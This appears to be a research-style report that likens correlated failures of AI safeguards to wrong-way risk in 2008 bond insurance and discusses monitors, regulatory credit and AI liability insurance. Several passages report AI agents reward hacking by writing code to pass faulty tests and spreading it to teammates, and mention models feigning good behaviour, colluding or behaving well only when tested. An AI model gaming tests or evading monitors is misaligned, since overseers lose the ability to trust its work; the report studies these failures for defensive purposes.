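Dung and Mai looked for shared causes by reasoning about when each of seven AI safety techniques might fail. They considered seven conditions. Developers may refuse to bear a technique's cost. AI capability may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early on to feign good behaviour, or may collude with one another. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour may cause general misbehaviour. Judging an answer may be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations.

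| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
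| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and the results train a stronger one | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit the way developers already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. The exception is collusion, which can undermine the other two but not human feedback. Adding AI feedback to human feedback is therefore rather like buying cover from a second bond insurer that is exposed to most of the same risks as the first.

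Debate and representation engineering are a better combination in theory, because the only condition that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour fails to carry over. That condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which Dung and Mai expect to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. It is also unclear whether debate works in practice.

This analysis rests on the judgement of two researchers, Dung and Mai, who call it "highly exploratory and uncertain". In their table, for example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. An entry in the table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, so two techniques with the same entry could fail at very different rates. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls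 that developers apply after training. Their table is useful for identifying possible shared failures, but nobody could calculate β from it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how often language models make mistakes on the same tasks, though mostly with exam questions. The results matter for safeguards because the monitor, and sometimes the filter, is a language model. If either tends to miss the same things as the model it checks, it may approve that model's mistakes.

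*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because many models will choose the same wrong answer if it is plausible. The percentages also don't measure how often both models were wrong.

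In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, allowing for accuracy. Two models that each get 90 per cent of questions right, with unrelated mistakes, will be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of them. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce, and it treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

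They also had nine models mark other models' written answers, and found that each gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

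Adding more checkers may not help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for instance by whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

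9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent votes. But the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and those people disagreed on many pairs. A safeguard that looks for clearly dangerous requests may face fewer ambiguous cases.

### Why correlations between pairs can mislead

A developer with three layers cannot work out how often all three fail together from how often each pair does. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous requests, each layer misses ten and each pair of layers misses two in common. If every pair misses the same two requests, those two get past all three layers. If each pair misses a different two, no request gets through, even though the figures for single layers and pairs are the same.

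Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a Gaussian copula that matched the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. Chen compares this with CDO pricing, where the same tool also understated how often everything would fail at once. He attributes the excess to a shared cause that affects all the models at once, which β represents. Seventeen problems is a small number, and faulty answer keys could explain a few of them. But even the bottom of Chen's 95 per cent range, 3.0 per cent, is above the prediction.

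### What different models add

A natural remedy is to use a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by counting how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim, using 15 models whose internal workings are open to inspection. With one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

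Their formula explains why. If each of two checkers has an error rate p and their errors have a correlation ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10 per cent, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Halving p instead lowers it to 2.0 per cent. A developer choosing a monitor should therefore prefer a much more accurate one from the same family to a less accurate one from a different family, unless the difference in correlation is unusually large.

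Some cases are also hard for every checker, whichever company built it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of one model on the same judgements and found that all three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Much of the excess arose because some cases were harder than others, and that part remained when different models replaced the copies.

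*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) similarly reports that the two most closely correlated safeguards, with a correlation of 0.646, both read the internal activity of the same network. But that figure was only 0.026 higher than the study's null model produced, so the shared design may have added little to the correlation.

Programs written separately by people can also fail together. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent. Most of the shared faults came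 from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131, roughly a threefold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once in a million tests, an improvement of several hundredfold.

Checks that work on a different principle may do better. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that a safeguard can only be independent relative to another safeguard, and that using different suppliers is poor evidence of independence when both trained on much the same text. For software, he recommends adding conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs, which can restore independence for the faults they cover. Access limits have a similar advantage, since disconnecting a computer from the internet does not depend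 on detecting a dangerous request. But independent tools will not help if every check follows the same mistaken specification.

### When one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that see each other's work can also fail through contagion. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The rules told agents to report faulty tests and forbade code written just to get past them. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code.

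Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a teammate cheat, because the teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 44 per cent cheated. In teams without the sentence or any label on the cheat, 6 per cent cheated when the record was empty and 64 per cent when it contained a teammate's cheat.

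In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Other agents could still see the cheats in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents shown them went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate after three rounds to 12 per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

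Someone who had tested the agents one at a time and assumed they cheat independently would have put the chance that three of them all cheat at 0.07 cubed, or about 0.03 per cent. For agents like these, β depends on what they can see of each other's work and is not a fixed property of the model.

The experiments have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so cheating does not always spread. But Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

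### Does protection weaken as the danger grows?

Everything so far concerns safeguards failing with one another. The case for wrong-way risk proper is an argument about capability, which might increase both the possible harm and the chance that safeguards fail:

1. More capable models can do more harm.
2. Greater capability also weakens some safeguards.
3. Developers test safeguards mostly in milder conditions, so the test results do not reveal the weakness.

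More capable models can do more harm. AISI has tested more than 30 leading models in areas including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and found that they are becoming competitive with human experts. A model with expert skills can help someone commit a crime that requires those skills, or make the kind of mistake an expert could make, without anyone supervising it.

The best objection is that a capable model can do harm only where it has the means to act, and that capability also helps defenders. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) ties the potential harm to how much access an agent has and how high the stakes are, both of which people can limit. Ghanem describes a 2025 competition run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in which AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in software and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those they found. Better defences could keep the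 total harm down even as models improve. But developers have commercial reasons to give more capable agents more access, because access makes them useful. The premise is therefore a plausible prediction, though greater capability does not make it inevitable.

**Safeguards may weaken as models become more capable.** Dung and Mai point out that people cannot accurately rate answers they cannot judge, so human feedback should become less reliable as models surpass their raters. Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar mistakes, which would likewise weaken a monitor. In December 2026, AISI researchers reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

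But other safeguards improve as models become more capable. A better model may be a more accurate monitor, and Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy does more than diversity to reduce shared errors. A better model may also follow its instructions more reliably, leaving the monitor less to catch. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes the possibility that models are getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

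Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000 and its monitor misses 10 per cent of the attempts, so one task in 10,000 ends in undetected harm. A newer model makes such an attempt in only one task out of 10,000, but its monitor misses 40 per cent of them, so undetected harm occurs in one task out of 25,000. If each undetected case does ten times as much damage as before, the newer model does four times as much damage per task on average, even though a count of incidents would make it look safer.

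Tests made up mostly of mild cases can hide how often safeguards fail in severe ones. In the example with mild and severe events, a test of 1,000 cases in realistic proportions would include about ten severe ones. The safeguards would fail in about five of these and five of the 990 mild cases, for an overall failure rate of 1 per cent. Only someone who sorted the failures by severity would see the weakness. Ten severe cases are also too few to give much reassurance, because a safeguard that fails in 26 per cent of such cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all ten.

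Some testers say they get far less time with models before release than they used to, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The most realistic tests can also be dangerous, and making them safer can make them less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access because an attacker would have it, then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after some agents misused that access.

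However, developers can create bad conditions to test a safeguard, whereas the banks could not stage a mortgage collapse to see whether a monoline would pay. Vaid deliberately created a bad condition and repeated it thousands of times. Ghanem proposes planting known flaws and comparing how often a checker misses them with how often it misses the flaws of the model it normally checks. A higher miss rate on the model's own flaws would show that the checker and the model tend to fail together. This premise therefore describes a common practice that developers could change, though they cannot test how a safeguard will perform on a model that does not exist yet.

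The argument is strongest for human feedback and monitoring, because a more capable model can directly make both harder. It is weaker for a filter that improves along with the models, and weaker still for a strict access limit. None of these experiments measured whether safeguards fail more often as the possible harm grows, so the covariance between failure and harm is unknown. For some safeguards it may be negative, which would make the risk right-way.

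### Where the comparison with 2008 breaks down

A bond insurer that sold too much protection for its capital could fail along with the assets it covered, because each claim it paid left less money for the next. This risk has no direct equivalent in an AI filter, which can block one request and then block the next just as well. The closest equivalent is in human review. If a monitor sends thousands of alerts to a few reviewers at once, they may miss the serious ones, much as an insurer that has paid kitchen-fire claims for years can run out of money when an earthquake brings many claims together.

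Developers can also repair a safeguard more easily than the monolines could raise capital. AISI paused its riskiest tests in August 2026 and had resumed most of its testing by October. But when a safeguard fails, as when a monitor misses an attack, there is usually nothing to recover from it. Merrill Lynch still collected 20 per cent of what XL owed it.

A larger difference, which makes the AI case worse, is that some people will try to defeat the safeguards. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model can choose when to test a safeguard and look for the cases it misses, whereas American homeowners did not stop paying their mortgages in order to ruin AIG. A safeguard that fails on one in 1,000 ordinary requests could fail far more often against a person who has found a request that gets past it. A low failure rate in testing would also be a poor guide to the risk from a model that behaved well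 only when it expected a test.

Kenyon and Green thought it too extreme for a bank to assume that a seller of credit protection would fail only when it owed the most. Nobody in the mortgage market was trying to make that happen, but an adversary has good reason to try to make AI safeguards fail when the danger is greatest.

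## How much regulatory credit an AI safeguard should earn

An AI regulator could give credit for good safeguards by reducing a developer's duties, much as bank regulators reduce capital requirements. To set the credit, the regulator needs to know what share of the expected harm the safeguard removes. With H again standing for harm, that share is:

Share of harm removed = 1 − E[H × 1(safeguard fails)] ÷ E[H]

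If attempts to misuse a model fall into groups, a safeguard's credit should be 1 minus its average failure rate across the groups, with each group weighted by its share of the expected harm.

### A filter that works 99 per cent of the time

Suppose a filter misses 1 per cent of all attempts to misuse a model. Suppose also that experts make 1 per cent of the attempts, and that the filter misses 50.5 per cent of theirs but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else's. How much harm the filter prevents depends on how much of the harm would come from experts.

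| Experts' share of the expected harm | Share of harm the filter removes |
|---|---|
| 1% (every attempt is equally harmful) | 99% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 54.5% |
| 100% (only experts can do serious harm) | 49.5% |

The filter and its overall failure rate are the same in every row. Which row is right depends on what different people could do with the model's help. Someone who knows the field, such as a biologist or a security engineer, has to judge that, because testing the filter doesn't measure it.

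Suppose the law required a developer to set aside $100 million against claims for a model with no safeguards. A 99 per cent credit for safeguards would cut that to $1 million. If only experts could do serious harm, the right amount to set aside would be $50.5 million.

Even a credit of 49.5 per cent may be too generous, because it is based on a rate per attempt. An expert who can try five times, with the same chance each time, has a 97 per cent chance of getting past the filter at least once. The developer can prevent some of this by closing accounts after a blocked request, so a regulator should test the filter and the account rules together.

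### Credit for the average failure rate

A regulator could give the filter credit for its 99 per cent average. An average is easy to measure, and two testers who use the same cases should get much the same result. The method works well when each failure does about the same amount of harm, as with spam.

But a developer can improve the average without improving the filter. If experts make one test attempt in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the measured failure rate drops from 1 to 0.55 per cent. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the same mix of cases in every test. That makes filters comparable, but expert attempts still count for only 1 per cent of the score. Weighting the cases by harm would correct the score, but the regulator would then need far more expert attempts to measure how often the filter fails against experts.

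### No credit

A regulator could instead base a developer's duties on what the model could do without any safeguards. The regulator would never have to estimate how a safeguard performs under attack, and if the rules were too strict, the mistake would cost the developer money without putting the public at risk.

The usual worry is that this removes a reason to build safeguards. Suppose a developer's full duties cost $20 million a year and credit reduces this cost in proportion. The developer can buy the filter described above for $2 million, or spend $6 million on one that misses only 5 per cent of expert attempts. Both filters miss 1 per cent of all attempts, and only experts can do serious harm. The table shows the developer's net gain or loss from each filter.

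| Basis for credit | $2 million filter | $6 million filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | gains $17.8 million | gains $13.8 million |
| No credit | loses $2 million | loses $6 million |
| Share of harm removed | gains $7.9 million | gains $13 million |

If safeguards earn no credit, the developer saves money by building neither filter. Credit based on average performance gives it a strong reason to build one, but rewards it for choosing the filter that lets half of the serious attempts through. The worry about incentives is therefore also an argument against basing credit on averages.

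Defenders of giving no credit can reply that the law may require safeguards directly, and that developers also want to avoid lawsuits and scandals. This is a good answer for the required minimum, but developers would still have little reason to exceed it, and regulators may not know enough to set it well.

### Credit for what survives severe tests

A regulator could also start from zero credit and add credit only for the harm that a developer's safeguards prevent under severe tests. This comes closest to what the regulator needs to measure, but it takes much more evidence.

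The tests must cover the safeguards together. Suppose the developer adds a second filter that also misses 50.5 per cent of expert attempts. If both filters miss the same attempts, the pair removes only 49.5 per cent of the harm. If their misses are unrelated, the pair removes 74.5 per cent, and if their misses overlap as little as possible, it removes 99 per cent. Testing each filter separately would give the same results in all three cases.

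The tests must also recreate the conditions of a real emergency. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms, all of which might have passed an inspection on the ground. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and only the last prevented a detonation.

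A developer needs many difficult tests to earn high credit. If its safeguards stop 59 expert attempts out of 59, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of such attempts. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 1 per cent takes 299 attempts without a miss. At two days per attempt, that is about 600 days of expert work. The attempts must also differ, since 59 versions of the same trick are little better evidence than one.

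Small developers may be unable to afford this testing, which is a reason for regulators to run shared testing centres. A harder problem is that no test includes an attack that nobody has thought of yet. A regulator can cap the credit at, say, 90 per cent however good the results are, but the cap is a guess. Even so, credit for tested performance seems the best of the three approaches where the tests are feasible. Where they are not, giving no credit is safer than relying on an average.

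The people who run the tests should not depend on the developer's approval for their next contract. They also need to measure what each safeguard adds to the others. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often. By giving credit for the combined result, regulators would reward developers for choosing such a technique when it reduces harm.

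### Withdrawing credit

A safeguard that passed in March may deserve less credit in September if attackers have found a way around it or the developer has given the model new tools. Withdrawing that credit could have an effect like that of the rating triggers that drained AIG of cash. One new attack might defeat several developers' filters, and those developers would all lose credit in the same week. They would compete for the same few testers, and hospitals and security teams that used their models might lose access at the same time, perhaps during the attacks that had exposed the weakness.

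The resemblance is only partial, because the collateral calls made AIG more likely to default, whereas restricting a model costs the developer revenue but reduces the harm the model can do. Suddenly withdrawing regulatory credit is therefore easier to defend when it limits what a dangerous model can reach than when it requires the developer to raise a large sum of money.

A regulator can also withdraw credit less abruptly if it gives less at the start and agrees on fallback measures in advance, such as cutting off internet access for users whose identity the developer has not checked. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternative safety methods in reserve for changed conditions. A developer that had done so could switch to another method while it repaired the original one.

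Withdrawing credit when a developer reports a failure also gives it a reason not to look for failures. A developer should therefore lose less credit for a failure it reports promptly than for one someone else discovers. Withdrawal has almost no effect once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can keep running their own copies. Safeguards on such a model should earn credit only if they still work after skilled people have tried to remove them.

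### What the law gives credit for now

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could affect the whole EU market. *Article 51* (European Commission) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can change this threshold, and *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the figure was still in the official text in July.

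A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. *Article 52* (European Commission) lets the provider argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, for example by showing that the model is much less capable than its training suggests.

Safeguards earn no credit toward this argument when the European Commission decides whether the extra duties apply to a model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission (2025) said that measures a provider has taken or plans to take are "not suitable grounds" for leaving a model out of the group. The provider can still use the same measures to meet its duty to reduce systemic risk.

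This division is sensible because, if a good filter took a model out of the group, the provider would no longer have to keep checking whether the filter worked. Bank capital rules had a similar fault before 2008. Once a monoline had guaranteed a CDO, the capital a bank had to hold against it did not rise as the CDO got worse.

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The guidelines are not binding law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

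Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a provider to divide each systemic risk into tiers and state which safeguards it would need at each tier. If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must also review its whole approach at least once a year, or sooner if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". This is close to a rule for withdrawing credit, except that the provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to judge whether it still meets them.

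The code lightens some duties for providers of models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these providers need not publish summaries of their safety reports. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes a similar exemption from hiring outside evaluators, based partly on comparable test scores. The exemption avoids repeating expensive work, but two models with similar scores may also have the same weaknesses, so a mistake in assessing the first would carry over to the second.

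The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the field of outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. Providers that follow the code can expect fewer requests for information, and the Commission may reduce their fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These benefits reward a company for following a process and do not depend directly on how much harm its safeguards prevent.

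The Act treats safeguards differently in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the ban applies to any system made for that purpose, and also to systems that a company sells without reasonable measures to prevent such use. Whether a general image generator can legally be sold can therefore depend on whether its safeguards count as "reasonable". A filter that works well on average might still fail against determined users.

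The Act also has a category of high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants. Whether a system falls into this category depends on what it is for, not on how safely it works. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system stays in the category even if a person is in charge of the final decision. Mayer Brown notes, however, that a system sold for general use will count as high-risk unless the provider's documents exclude such uses.

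California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, also bases its coverage on size. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Good safeguards help them comply but do not exempt them from the law.

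### Insurance against AI losses

A regulator might also relax other duties in return for liability insurance, which pays people whom an AI system has harmed. The problem of 2008 could then recur almost exactly, because many customers of one insurer may rely on the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon warned in November 2025 that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes his warning.

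Suppose an insurer has $2 billion to pay claims and has sold 1,000 companies $10 million of cover each. In a normal year, ten companies claim the full amount, costing the insurer $100 million. If a fault in a model they all use leads 400 to claim the full amount, the insurer owes $4 billion and can pay only half, so a regulator that had counted each policy at $10 million should have counted it at $5 million. Buying from a different insurer would not help a company much if that insurer's customers used the same model.

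The monolines kept selling cover on CDOs as the danger grew, whereas insurers today are mostly trying to avoid AI losses. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI losses from company policies, and that regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests by April. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

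Some cover is still available. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that AI losses continue to fall within many existing policies. A table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks about 80 per cent of the combinations as excluded. But a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk, so the share of risks with no cover at all must be smaller than 80 per cent.

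Specialist insurers offer up to $25 million or $50 million in cover per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, who may recover little from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid it in the previous 12 months. A company that had paid $200,000 and lost $10 million could recover at most $200,000, except in certain cases, such as copyright claims, where OpenAI offers more.

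The closest parallel with AIG may be silent cover, the insurers' term for cover under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind, and that nobody had priced it. The company sells AI insurance, so it gains if customers worry about gaps in their existing policies. Unlike the monolines, large insurers have many other kinds of business, and it would take a very large AI loss to ruin them. But if they have not added up the AI losses they have agreed to cover, their customers cannot know how much of those losses they could pay.

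OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. CSIS calls this "a balance sheet partition". A captive carries wrong-way risk, much like a put option that a company sells on its own shares, because claims large enough to ruin the developer could exhaust the captive too. A regulator should give credit only for money that is already in the captive and that neither the parent nor its other creditors can take.

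CSIS hopes that insurers will eventually make AI safer by charging careful customers less. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* also urges insurers to reward good practice instead of excluding AI. But cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and seldom enforced strict security requirements. An AI insurer might also reward the wrong thing. Munich Re sells cover that pays out when a model's accuracy or error rate misses an agreed target. This is useful to a customer that depends on average performance, but those measures could miss a rare and very harmful failure.

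Governments can insure losses too large for private companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear power companies must. CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses above an amount the industry would pay itself. A government could probably still pay after a disaster that had ruined private insurers, so its promise would carry much less wrong-way risk. Taxpayers would bear the cost unless developers paid for the cover in advance. AIG's customers did not pay in advance for their rescue. CSIS also points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses that have no regulator in common. Officials would have to decide which of the businesses' claims came from the same fault before they knew whether the government owed anything.
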